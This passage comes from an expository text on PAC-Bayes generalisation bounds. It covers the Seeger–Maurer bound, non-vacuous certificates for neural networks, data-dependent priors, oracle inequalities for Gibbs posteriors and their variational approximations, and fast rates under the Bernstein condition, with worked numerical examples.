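For losses between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior satisfies

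kl( E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] | E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] ) ≤ B, where B = ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/ε) )/n.

The proof has the same four steps, with n·kl(r(θ)|R(θ)) in place of λ(R(θ) − r(θ)). Under the 0-1 loss the expectation in the first step is a sum over the possible numbers of errors k. In each term the unknown R(θ) cancels, which leaves

Σ_k (n choose k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

This depends only on n, and Maurer proved that it is at most 2√n. The certificate is the largest p for which kl(q|p) ≤ B, where q is the posterior's average empirical risk. A computer can find it by bisection.

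If q = 0, then kl(0|p) = −log(1 − p), so the certificate is 1 − e^(−B), which is less than B. The bound is then of order 1/n, apart from the logarithm, because a hypothesis with risk p makes no errors on n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so a risk well above 1/n would almost certainly have produced an error.

Explicit formulas are easier to optimise than an inverse. Three of them follow from the derivative of kl(q|p) with respect to p, which is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, integrating from q to p gives kl(q|p) ≥ 2(p − q)², known as Pinsker's inequality, and so

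p ≤ q + √(B/2).

For t between q and p, t(1 − t) is also at most p. This gives kl(q|p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), and hence p ≤ q + √(2pB). Solving the quadratic and simplifying leads to

p ≤ q + √(2qB) + 2B.

Alternatively, √(2pB) ≤ γp/2 + B/γ for any γ between 0 and 2, so

p ≤ ( q + B/γ ) / ( 1 − γ/2 ).

The γ version follows from the Seeger–Maurer bound by algebra alone, so it holds for all γ simultaneously. A learner can therefore alternate between improving γ and improving the posterior. For a given γ, the posterior that minimises the bound is the Gibbs posterior with λ = γn.

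The table compares certificates for a single classifier out of 1,000, with a uniform prior, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence.

| Bound | Empirical error 0.2 | Empirical error 0.02 | Empirical error 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni, simple form | 0.222 | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| Catoni, 2007 form with the best λ | 0.218 | 0.027 | 0.0010 |
| Seeger–Maurer | 0.223 | 0.029 | 0.0015 |
| q + √(B/2) | 0.228 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
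| q + √(2qB) + 2B | 0.228 | 0.031 | 0.0030 |

The choice of bound hardly matters at an error of 0.2, but at zero error the certificates differ by a factor of almost thirty. With the best λ, Catoni's 2007 form is the Seeger–Maurer bound without the term log(2√n). Avoiding the choice of λ generally adds this term. The same proof works with any convex function of the two error rates in place of kl. Alquier reports that, apart from the logarithmic term, none of these functions seems to give a smaller bound in expectation than kl.

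### Certificates for neural networks

For a large network, a naive choice of prior and posterior gives a vacuous bound. Alquier's example is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units that takes 100 × 100 pixel images and has weights of +1 or −1. Under a uniform prior on the 1,000,100 weights, a point mass on one network has divergence 1,000,100 × log 2 ≈ 693,000. For n = 10,000, the simple bound then adds √(693,000/20,000) ≈ 5.9 to the training error, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

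In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They took a Gaussian posterior over the weights and used stochastic gradient descent to minimise a version of the Seeger–Maurer bound. Since gradient descent needs a smooth objective, they replaced the 0-1 loss with a convex upper bound during training. They chose the prior's variance from a grid and centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, because centring it on zero worked badly.

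The method depends on flat minima, which are regions where the weights can change considerably without raising the empirical risk. A wide Gaussian posterior around a flat minimum therefore still has low empirical risk, and it is closer to the prior than a narrow one. Around a sharp minimum, the posterior must be narrow to keep the empirical risk low, which increases the KL divergence.

Dziugaite and Roy's certificates were between 0.16 and 0.22, while their randomised networks had an error of about 0.03. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reached a certificate of 0.0279 on MNIST with a test error of about 0.02. Much of the improvement came from a better prior.

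### Priors trained on part of the data

The prior may depend on data that are not used to evaluate the bound. A learner can therefore split the sample, train a network on one part, and centre the prior on the trained weights. Given the first part, the prior is fixed, so the PAC-Bayes bound applies to the remaining examples. The posterior may depend on all the data, but the empirical risk and n in the bound refer only to the second part. Splitting the sample reduces n, but it also makes the KL divergence much smaller.

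With the 1,000 classifiers, for instance, a learner could find the one with the fewest errors on 5,000 of the examples and put all the prior weight on it. If the posterior also puts all its weight on that classifier, the divergence is zero. An empirical error of 0.2 on the other 5,000 examples then gives a certificate of 0.2 + √(log(20)/10,000) ≈ 0.217, compared with 0.222 for the uniform prior on the full sample.

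But in that case the posterior has learned nothing from the second half, and the certificate is just a test-set bound. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that something similar happens with neural networks. Tight certificates need a prior with small variance, which keeps the posterior close to the prior. In their reanalysis of fourteen results from Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, an ordinary test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificate in thirteen.

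Some uses of PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this flaw. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also give an example with two predictors and 500 examples, where one predictor makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. A uniform prior has average empirical risk 0.25, yet the Gibbs posterior gets a certificate of 0.062. The posterior can learn from the data here with only a small complexity penalty, because the prior already gives half its weight to the predictor that makes no training errors.

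Their general result is that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best certificate any posterior can achieve depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. In Catoni's simple bound, for example, the minimum −(1/λ) log E_{θ∼π}[exp(−λ r(θ))] depends on the hypotheses only through their empirical risk. The number of parameters has no direct effect. This may explain the experimenters' surprising finding that the KL divergence did not grow with the size of the network when they had trained the prior on data.

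A good certificate requires a prior that already favours good predictors. Catoni's simple bound can certify an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples with confidence 0.965 only if the prior gives probability of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with training error below 1.65%. On MNIST, guessing every label at random achieves such an error with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the prior's predictors already sorted the images perfectly into the ten digits, and only the matching of digits to groups was random, the probability would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is enough. With twenty groups it would be about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small.

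Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that certificates with trained priors show that a network generalises but not why. They note that Sanae Lotfi and co-authors obtained tight bounds in 2022 without using data in the prior, by favouring compressible networks. They attribute any explanation of generalisation in that work to compression rather than to PAC-Bayes theory.

There are ways to use data in the prior without splitting the sample. Dziugaite and Roy showed that the whole sample can inform the prior if the procedure is η-differentially private, which means that replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^η. As Alquier presents the result, the bound on kl becomes

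( KL(ρ‖π) + log(4√n/ε) )/n + η²/2 + η √( log(4/ε)/(2n) ).

The extra terms are small only if no single example has much influence on the prior. Catoni's localised priors instead avoid the split by giving more weight to hypotheses with low true risk.

### Bounds for a single draw

All of these certificates apply to the average risk under the posterior. For someone who keeps a single draw, Alquier derives a bound by replacing the Donsker–Varadhan step with a simpler reweighting. An average under π is at least the average under ρ with each hypothesis weighted by π(θ)/ρ(θ), so

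E_S E_{θ∼ρ}[ exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) − log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) ).

Markov's inequality, applied to the draw of the sample and the hypothesis together, gives

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + λC²/(8n) + ( log(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) + log(1/ε) )/λ

with probability at least 1 − ε. Unlike the bound on the average, this does not hold for all posteriors at once. The learner must settle on the procedure that produces ρ before seeing the data.

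For a Gibbs posterior, the log ratio is −λ r(θ) − log E_{θ′∼π}[exp(−λ r(θ′))]. Dividing by λ turns the first term into −r(θ), which cancels the empirical risk r(θ) in the bound. The bound is therefore the same for every draw, and it equals the bound on the posterior's average risk. Catoni points out that the two bounds also coincide in the 2007 form.

When losses are at most 1, the log ratio of a Gibbs posterior never exceeds λ. Many earlier bounds relied on this fact and became vacuous once λ exceeded n. But experiments show that Gibbs posteriors with larger λ can still generalise well on easy data. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives a single-draw bound that allows for this. It has the Seeger–Maurer form, with the KL divergence replaced by the smallest value, over all t, of

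λt + log( 1 / π{ θ′ : r(θ′) ≤ r(θ) + t } ).

A drawn hypothesis therefore has a better guarantee if the prior gives more total weight to hypotheses that fit the data about as well or better. These hypotheses can be far apart, since the weights of separate regions add up. This supports the belief that wide minima help generalisation. It also answers the old objection that rescaling a network's parameters can make a wide minimum narrow without changing any prediction. Rescaling transforms the prior too, so the region's weight stays the same.

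Maurer's bound is hard to use as a certificate. With 10,000 examples, λ = 100,000 and a gap of about 0.01, the prior must give probability of about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, to hypotheses with training error below 0.001. This is a weak requirement, but no one could check it by sampling. Maurer accepts that the bound seems incomputable, even though it depends only on the data and the prior.

### Bounds for non-random predictors

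The predictor at the posterior mean, θ̄, is deterministic. The same certificate applies to it by Jensen's inequality if the loss is convex in the parameters, but the loss of a neural network is not.

Much of the earlier work relied on margins, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest. If typical changes to the weights move the scores by less than the margin, the randomised and the fixed network choose the same label. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, take a different route that starts from an identity:

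R(θ̄) − r(θ̄) = ( E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] ) + Ω,

Ω = ( R(θ̄) − E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] ) − ( r(θ̄) − E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] ).

A PAC-Bayes bound controls the first bracket. The remainder Ω is exactly what removing the randomness adds. It is itself a kind of generalisation gap, the difference between how much averaging over the posterior changes the loss on new data and how much it changes the loss on the training data. For smooth losses and smooth networks, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound Ω by terms that shrink like 1/√n and depend on how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its weights. Some margin-based bounds contain a term that does not vanish as the sample grows.

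The method does not yet give useful certificates for neural networks. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, both their bound and an earlier margin bound equalled 1 at the true sample size. To compare the two bounds, they had to compute them as if the sample were much larger. They also replaced some worst-case quantities with the largest values observed during training, which favours their bound. As they widened the network, the test error stayed roughly constant, while their bound grew approximately as the width to the power 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the learning rate, and the margin bound grew faster.

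### What a certificate leaves open

The learner with 1,000 classifiers can see that 0.200 of the 0.222 certificate comes from the training error and 0.022 from the added margin. With four times as many examples, the margin would fall to 0.011 if the training error and the KL divergence stayed the same, but both can change. A posterior fitted to a larger sample may have a higher training error because there is more noise to fit, or a lower one because better hypotheses are easier to identify, and the certificate can't be used to predict which will happen.

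A certificate computed from the training data does not show whether another posterior would have lower risk. For a given λ, the Gibbs posterior gets the smallest certificate from Catoni's simple bound, but some posterior with a larger KL divergence may have lower risk. More than four fifths of each of Dziugaite and Roy's certificates was slack, and detecting it required separate test data. None of these formulas includes R*, so comparing a posterior with the best hypothesis requires an oracle inequality.

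## From a gap bound to an excess-risk bound

McAllester's first PAC-Bayes bounds, published in 1998 and 1999, were all empirical, meaning that a learner could compute them from the training data. Catoni proved the first oracle inequalities of the PAC-Bayes type in a 2003 preprint, in lecture notes published in 2004 and in the 2007 monograph. In the monograph, Catoni explains that empirical bounds help to build, compare and select predictors, while "non random" bounds show how fast a predictor's risk converges. Alquier adds that both are useful in practice because nobody knows in advance whether a new method will get a small certificate, and an oracle inequality is the best way to check that it could.

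The simplest oracle inequality follows almost directly from Catoni's simple bound, provided that the learner picks the posterior by minimising that bound.

### The Gibbs posterior as a minimiser

For a given λ, let ρ̂ be the Gibbs posterior:

ρ̂(θ) = exp(−λ r(θ)) π(θ) / Z, where Z = E_{θ∼π}[ exp(−λ r(θ)) ].

For every posterior ρ, the identity behind the Donsker–Varadhan formula, with h = −λr, gives

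E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) log Z + KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ.

The left side is the part of Catoni's simple bound that depends on the posterior. As we saw earlier, the Gibbs posterior ρ̂ minimises it, and the bound for any other posterior ρ is larger by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ.

The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula, with energy in place of empirical risk, describes a system of particles at a given temperature. Increasing λ corresponds to lowering the temperature, and it concentrates the posterior on the hypotheses with the lowest empirical risk. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and λ = n, the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, although such losses are rarely bounded.

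In the example with 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, a suitable value is λ ≈ 743. Each additional training error multiplies a classifier's weight by exp(−743/10,000), which reduces it by about 7%. A hundred additional errors reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,700.

### The oracle inequality in expectation

Using Jensen's inequality instead of Markov's in the last step of the proof of the simple bound gives a version in expectation. For any method that turns a sample into a posterior ρ̃,

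E_S E_{θ∼ρ̃}[R(θ)] ≤ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ̃}[r(θ)] + λC²/(8n) + KL(ρ̃‖π)/λ ].

Apply this to the Gibbs posterior, and choose a comparison distribution ρ that does not depend on the sample. Since ρ̂ is the minimiser, every sample satisfies

E_{θ∼ρ̂}[r(θ)] + KL(ρ̂‖π)/λ ≤ E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ.

Now average over samples. The comparison distribution is fixed, so its KL divergence is a constant and its average empirical risk has expected value E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)]. This holds for every fixed ρ, and therefore

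E_S E_{θ∼ρ̂}[R(θ)] ≤ inf over ρ of { E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] + λC²/(8n) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ }.

The training data no longer appear on the right side. The comparison distribution ρ may depend on the unknown true risk, but the learner never has to find ρ. Alquier (2024) points out in *PAC-Bayes bounds* that any choice of ρ gives a valid bound, so applying the inequality means choosing a ρ that has low risk and is not too far from the prior.

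### The bound for 1,000 classifiers

With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, a natural comparison is a point mass on θ*, whose KL divergence is log M. The oracle inequality becomes

expected excess risk ≤ λC²/(8n) + (log M)/λ.

The earlier identity split excess risk into the gap, the posterior's training loss minus that of θ*, and a term that averages to zero. The gap bound limits the expected value of the first part to λC²/(8n) plus the expected value of KL(ρ̂‖π)/λ. It does nothing about the second part, which was the source of almost all the excess risk in the earlier example. The minimising property controls it:

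E_{θ∼ρ̂}[r(θ)] − r(θ*) ≤ ( log M − KL(ρ̂‖π) )/λ.

When we add the two bounds, the Gibbs posterior's own divergence from the prior cancels. A Gibbs posterior further from the prior may have a larger gap, but it must fit the training data correspondingly better.

The best λ is √(8n log M)/C, which gives

expected excess risk ≤ C √( log M/(2n) ).

For M = 1,000, n = 10,000 and C = 1, λ is about 743 and the bound is about 0.019. Alquier misprints the formula for λ with log M in the denominator, which would give λ ≈ 108 and a bound of 0.066.

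The learner can calculate the bound of 0.019 before collecting any data, and it holds for any 1,000 classifiers and any distribution of examples. R* remains unknown, so the inequality is not a certificate for the risk. But it shows that, with the same class, more data could reduce the expected risk by at most 0.019.

Empirical risk minimisation satisfies the same inequality. Under a uniform prior, all point masses have the same KL divergence from the prior, so the empirical risk minimiser has the smallest bound among them, and the comparison with θ* is the same as before. For empirical risk minimisation, λ appears only in the proof, but the Gibbs posterior itself depends on λ, and Alquier warns that a bad choice harms the predictions as well as the bound.

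### The high-probability version

The averaging step is not available on a single sample, where the comparison distribution may have an empirical risk well above its true risk. A high-probability version therefore also needs the reverse of the simple bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so the same proof with r − R in place of R − r shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε/2, every ρ satisfies

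E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] ≤ E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/ε) )/λ.

The original bound also holds with probability at least 1 − ε/2, and the two hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. The original limits the risk of ρ̂ by the empirical risk of ρ plus a remainder, and the reverse limits the empirical risk of ρ by its true risk plus the same remainder. Combining them gives

E_{θ∼ρ̂}[R(θ)] ≤ inf over ρ of { E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] + λC²/(4n) + 2( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/ε) )/λ }.

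For the 1,000 classifiers at 95% confidence, the best λ is about 921 and the excess risk is at most 0.046.

We can avoid some of this increase. The reverse inequality covers all distributions at once, but we need it only for one comparison distribution, which we can choose before seeing the data. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to θ* alone adds √(log(2/ε)/(2n)) ≈ 0.014 to the original remainder of 0.023, for a total of 0.037.

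### A model with d parameters

In a continuous class, a point mass on θ* has infinite divergence from a smooth prior, so the comparison distribution must be spread around θ*. We assume θ has d coordinates, the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the loss changes by at most L times the distance between two parameter vectors. We compare the Gibbs posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ* with standard deviation s in each coordinate.

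A draw from this Gaussian lies on average at most s√d from θ*, so its average risk is at most R* + Ls√d. A smaller s reduces this risk but increases the KL divergence. Choosing s = σ/√n, the earlier formula for two Gaussians gives

KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log n.

The logarithm arises because the comparison Gaussian is narrower than the prior by a factor of √n in each of the d coordinates. With the best λ, the oracle inequality becomes

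expected excess risk ≤ Lσ √(d/n) + C √( ( ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log n )/(2n) ).

If θ* is not too far from the origin, the largest term for large n is of order √(d log n/n). In the same calculation, a finite class would need n^(d/2) hypotheses to give the same logarithm, which is 10²⁰ for d = 10 and n = 10,000. With these values of d and n, and with C, L, σ and ‖θ*‖ all equal to 1, the bound is about 0.08.

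The best λ here depends on ‖θ*‖, which the learner does not know. The learner can either assume an upper limit for ‖θ*‖ or choose λ from a grid of k values by minimising the certificate jointly over λ and the posterior. In the second case, the high-probability oracle inequality therefore also takes the smallest value over the grid, with log(2k/ε) in place of log(2/ε).

Gaussians are convenient but not essential. Chérief-Abdellatif (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Meets Variational Inference*, takes as the comparison the prior itself, restricted to hypotheses with excess risk at most δ. Its divergence is minus the log of the prior probability of that set, so

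expected excess risk ≤ inf over δ of { δ + (1/λ) log( 1/π{θ : R(θ) ≤ R* + δ} ) } + λC²/(8n).

A common assumption, the prior mass condition, is that this probability is at least (δ/c)^D for small δ, where c and D are constants. In many models D is the number of parameters. Taking δ = D/λ and λ of order √(nD) gives a bound of order √(D/n), up to a logarithm. Adding parameters does not increase this bound if the prior still gives enough weight to nearly optimal hypotheses.

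### What an arbitrary posterior gets

Because the simple bound holds for all posteriors, a posterior chosen in some other way still has a bound on its gap. But nothing guarantees that its training loss plus KL term is as small as that of the comparison distribution, and the oracle inequality depends on that. The identity for the Gibbs posterior shows how much is missing. For any method ρ̃,

E_S E_{θ∼ρ̃}[R(θ)] ≤ inf over ρ of { E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] + λC²/(8n) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ } + E_S[ KL(ρ̃‖ρ̂) ]/λ.

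The last term measures how far the method falls short of minimising the bound.

The earlier learner ignores the data and keeps the uniform prior. When 999 of the classifiers are coin flips, its divergence from the prior is zero, but its divergence from the Gibbs posterior is very large, because ρ̂ gives almost no weight to classifiers that are wrong half the time. With λ = 743, the last term is about 0.290, so the bound on excess risk is about 0.309, compared with a true excess risk of 0.300.

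### Gaussian approximations

Computing a Gibbs posterior exactly is often impractical, because Z is an average over the whole class. Monte Carlo methods can sample from ρ̂ without computing Z, but they are often too slow for large datasets or models. A variational approximation replaces ρ̂ with the distribution ρ in a manageable family F, such as the Gaussians, that minimises KL(ρ‖ρ̂).

By the identity above, the closest member of F also minimises E_{θ∼ρ}[r(θ)] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ over F, so the learner can find it without calculating Z. Chérief-Abdellatif calls the two descriptions "update-then-project" and "constrain-then-optimize". The second is more useful here because it shows that the oracle inequality still holds if the comparison distribution belongs to F. In the model with d parameters, the comparison distribution was a Gaussian with the same variance in every coordinate, so a learner that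 searches only among such Gaussians gets the same bound as one that uses the Gibbs posterior.

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, made this general. In the high-probability bound, restricting the posterior to F adds exactly

(2/λ) · inf over ρ in F of KL(ρ‖π′),

where π′ is proportional to exp(−λR(θ)/2) π(θ), a Gibbs distribution that uses the true risk and half the inverse temperature. The approximation preserves the rate of convergence if this term shrinks at least as fast as the rest of the remainder. Nobody needs to check how closely the approximation matches the Gibbs posterior on the actual sample.

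Their main example is linear classification with the 0-1 loss. This loss jumps when a prediction changes, so the Lipschitz argument fails. They instead assume that two unit coefficient vectors that are close together rarely classify an input differently, which is true when the direction of the inputs has a bounded density. With λ = √(nd) and a prior standard deviation of 1/√d, the Gibbs posterior and its Gaussian approximations all have excess risk of order √(d/n) log n. The constants are large. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the leading term, √(d/n) log(4e²n), is alone about 0.4.

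Alquier and colleagues also compared the methods on seven standard datasets. Gaussians with a full covariance matrix had test errors no higher than Monte Carlo sampling on six of them. Gaussians with independent coordinates did much worse on some, with an error of 35.1% on a breast cancer dataset where the other two methods had 1.1%. The theory gives both families the same rate, but it assumes that the learner finds the best member of the family. With the 0-1 loss the optimisation problem is not convex, so a search can stop at a poor local optimum. Alquier and colleagues suggest that the poor results could come either from such local optima or from the restriction to independent coordinates.

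Replacing the 0-1 loss with the hinge loss makes the problem convex. This let Alquier and colleagues bound the risk after k steps of an optimiser, with an extra term proportional to 1/√(k+1). Their bound is relative to the smallest hinge risk in the class, and the classifier that achieves it may not be the one that makes the fewest errors.

### Why the rate stays slow

All of these bounds contain λC²/(8n) and a complexity term K/λ. Whatever the value of λ,

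λC²/(8n) + K/λ ≥ C √( K/(2n) ).

A better prior or a smaller class can reduce K, but the bound still shrinks like 1/√n.

The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for fluctuations in the empirical risk of each hypothesis separately. These fluctuations do not disappear near θ*, so this argument cannot rule out a difference of about 1/√n between the risks of two hypotheses with equal training error. The sharper certificates for error rates have the same limitation when the labels are noisy, since they give a rate of 1/n only if some hypothesis makes almost no errors.

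In the worst case, no method can do better. Suppose that the class has two classifiers, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1, and that 50.5% of the labels share one value, but the learner doesn't know which. With 10,000 examples, the proportion of ones in the sample has a standard deviation of 0.5%. A learner that follows the majority picks the wrong classifier about one time in six, and no other rule errs less often in both cases. The wrong classifier has an excess risk of 0.01, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0016. The oracle inequality for M = 2 gives 0.0059, less than four times as large.

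Many problems are easier than this, including the one with 1,000 classifiers and 20% label noise, where the empirical risk minimiser had excess risk below 0.003 with probability 0.95. There the slow rate comes partly from the proof and partly from using the small λ derived in it. Suppose that each of the other 999 classifiers disagrees with the correct labels on 1.2% of inputs, so its excess risk is 0.0072. At λ = 743, each typically gets less than 1% as much weight as θ*, but together they get more than four fifths of the posterior weight, and the posterior's excess risk is about 0.006.

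Increasing λ tenfold would put almost all the weight on θ*, but the bound would rise from 0.019 to 0.094 because the Hoeffding term grows in proportion to λ. Justifying such a large λ requires an inequality with a smaller allowance for fluctuations when a hypothesis is close to θ*.

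## Faster rates from comparing each hypothesis with the best one

When θ is close to θ*, the difference r(θ) − r(θ*) is much less noisy than r(θ) alone, so applying the PAC-Bayes proof to relative losses can give a faster rate. The learner cannot compute relative losses, because θ* is unknown, but they are needed only in the proof.

### The Bernstein condition

Write ℓ(θ) for the loss of θ on a random example. The Bernstein condition with constant K requires every hypothesis in the class to satisfy

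E[ (ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*))² ] ≤ K ( R(θ) − R* ).

The left side is at least the variance of the relative loss, and the right side is K times its mean. A hypothesis almost as good as θ* must therefore have almost the same loss as θ* on most examples.

Fast rates are older than this condition. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) traces them to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which gave a rate of 1/n for empirical risk minimisation when some hypothesis makes no errors and 1/√n otherwise. Alexandre Tsybakov later showed that classification with noisy labels can also have fast rates, and in 2006 Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson named the general condition.

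The condition is easiest to check when the best hypothesis makes no errors. Then ℓ(θ*) = 0, so the relative loss is ℓ(θ). A loss between 0 and C satisfies ℓ² ≤ Cℓ, so the condition holds with K = C. For the 0-1 loss, K = 1.

Now suppose that noise flips each label with probability p < 1/2 and that the class contains the optimal classifier. If θ disagrees with θ* on a fraction d of inputs, the relative loss has expected square d and mean (1 − p)d − pd = (1 − 2p)d. Hence

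K = 1/(1 − 2p).

For the 1,000 classifiers with 20% label noise, K ≈ 1.67. As p approaches 1/2, K grows without limit, because a classifier can then disagree with θ* on many inputs and still have almost the same risk.

The flip probability may vary between inputs as long as it never exceeds p. This is a version of the margin condition introduced by Enno Mammen and Tsybakov. This version requires that, for every input, the conditional probability of label 1 differs from 1/2 by at least some β > 0, which gives K = 1/(2β). "Margin" here refers to the label probabilities, not to a network's scores. The class must still contain the optimal classifier. Otherwise, another hypothesis could correct the errors of θ* in one region and make new ones elsewhere, and so have nearly the same risk even though the two disagree on many inputs.

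With some losses, the condition holds whatever the noise. Suppose that the loss changes by at most L times the change in the prediction, and that it is strongly convex with constant μ. This means that for two predictions a distance D apart, the loss at their midpoint is below the average of their two losses by at least μD²/8. Suppose also that the class is convex, so it contains the midpoint m of θ and θ*. Alquier reproduces a short proof by Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe:

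E[ (ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*))² ] ≤ L² E[D²]

≤ (8L²/μ) [ (R(θ) + R*)/2 − R(m) ]

≤ (8L²/μ) [ (R(θ) + R*)/2 − R* ]

= (4L²/μ) ( R(θ) − R* ).

The last inequality holds because m belongs to the class, so its risk is at least R*. For squared error with predictions and labels between 0 and 1, L = 2 and μ = 2, which gives K = 8.

### The fast-rate theorem

The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's. Let U₁, …, U_n be independent copies of a random variable U that never exceeds C. Then for t > 0,

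E[ exp( t Σ (U_i − E[U_i]) ) ] ≤ exp( n t² g(Ct) E[U²] ), where g(x) = (e^x − 1 − x)/x².

The function g is increasing, so e^(tU) ≤ 1 + tU + t²U² g(Ct). Taking expectations and using 1 + x ≤ e^x gives the inequality. Bernstein's inequality has E[U²] in place of the C² in Hoeffding's, and E[U²] can be much smaller.

We apply it to U = ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ) with t = λ/n, and use the Bernstein condition to bound E[U²]:

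E_S[ exp( λ[ (R(θ) − R*) − (r(θ) − r(θ*)) ] ) ] ≤ exp( (λ²K/n) g(λC/n) (R(θ) − R*) ).

The allowance for chance on the right is now proportional to the excess risk, so the excess risk on the left can absorb it. Take λ = n/max(2K, C). Then λK/n is at most 1/2, and g(λC/n) is at most g(1) ≈ 0.72. The exponent on the right is therefore at most half of λ(R(θ) − R*), and moving it to the left gives

E_S[ exp( λ[ ½(R(θ) − R*) − (r(θ) − r(θ*)) ] ) ] ≤ 1.

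The remaining steps are familiar. Averaging over the prior, applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula and using Jensen's inequality gives, for the Gibbs posterior ρ̂,

½ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ̂}[R(θ)] − R* ] ≤ E_S[ E_{θ∼ρ̂}[r(θ)] − r(θ*) + KL(ρ̂‖π)/λ ].

Nobody can compute r(θ*), but it is the same for every posterior, so the Gibbs posterior still minimises the expression inside the expectation on the right. Replacing ρ̂ there with any fixed ρ can only increase it, and the empirical risks then average to true risks:

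E_S E_{θ∼ρ̂}[R(θ)] − R* ≤ 2 inf over ρ of { E_{θ∼ρ}[R(θ)] − R* + max(2K, C) KL(ρ‖π)/n }.

The term λC²/(8n) no longer appears, so λ can grow in proportion to n. The algorithm is still the Gibbs posterior, but with a larger inverse temperature. To choose λ, the learner must know K or an upper bound on it.

With M hypotheses and a uniform prior, taking a point mass on θ* for ρ gives

expected excess risk ≤ 2 max(2K, C) (log M)/n.

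The high-probability version is also simpler than before, since we need no reverse inequality to compare with θ*, which has zero relative loss on every sample. Using Markov's inequality instead of Jensen's adds log(1/ε)/λ to the right side. So with probability at least 1 − ε, the excess risk is at most 2 max(2K, C) log(M/ε)/n. Empirical risk minimisation satisfies the same two bounds, by the argument used for the slow rate.

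### What the theorem gives for noisy labels

For the 1,000 classifiers with n = 10,000, the expected excess risk is at most 0.0046 with the theorem's value of λ = 3,000, compared with 0.019 from the slow-rate inequality. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.0066 instead of 0.037. With a million examples, the expected excess risk is at most 0.00005, well below the standard deviation of 0.0004 for r(θ*).

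The larger λ also improves the predictions. In the difficult version of the problem, where each of the other 999 classifiers disagrees with the correct labels on 1.2% of inputs, they held more than four fifths of the posterior weight at λ = 743. At λ = 3,000, their expected total weight is below 0.0001.

Part of the 0.0046 is due to rounding in the proof. Keeping g exact and choosing the best λ, about 4,700, reduces the bound to 0.0027. The noise level matters more:

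| Flip probability p | K | Fast-rate bound, n = 10,000 | Fast-rate bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0028 | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.0046 | 0.00005 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.028 | 0.00028 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.0014 |

The slow-rate bounds are 0.019 and 0.0019 at every noise level. With 10,000 examples, the fast-rate bound is therefore better only if p is below about 0.43. At p = 0.49 the fast-rate bound is useless, because no classifier can have excess risk above 1 − 2p = 0.02.

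In a model with d parameters, the comparison distribution is again a Gaussian centred on θ*, but should now be narrower. Alquier uses a standard deviation of √d/n in each coordinate. This makes the average excess risk under ρ at most Ld/n, where L now limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and the KL divergence grows only logarithmically as the Gaussian narrows. The bound is then of order (d log n)/n. For the earlier example with d = 10 and K = 1, the bound is about 0.032 instead of 0.08 when n = 10,000, and about 0.0005 instead of 0.009 when n = 1,000,000. Catoni's localised priors can remove the factor log n.

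### Rates between 1/√n and 1/n

Many problems satisfy only a weaker version of the condition, with an exponent κ ≥ 1:

E[ (ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*))² ] ≤ K ( R(θ) − R* )^(1/κ).

Van Erven and colleagues write β for 1/κ. Setting κ = 1 recovers the original condition, and a larger κ allows more variance in the relative losses of good hypotheses.

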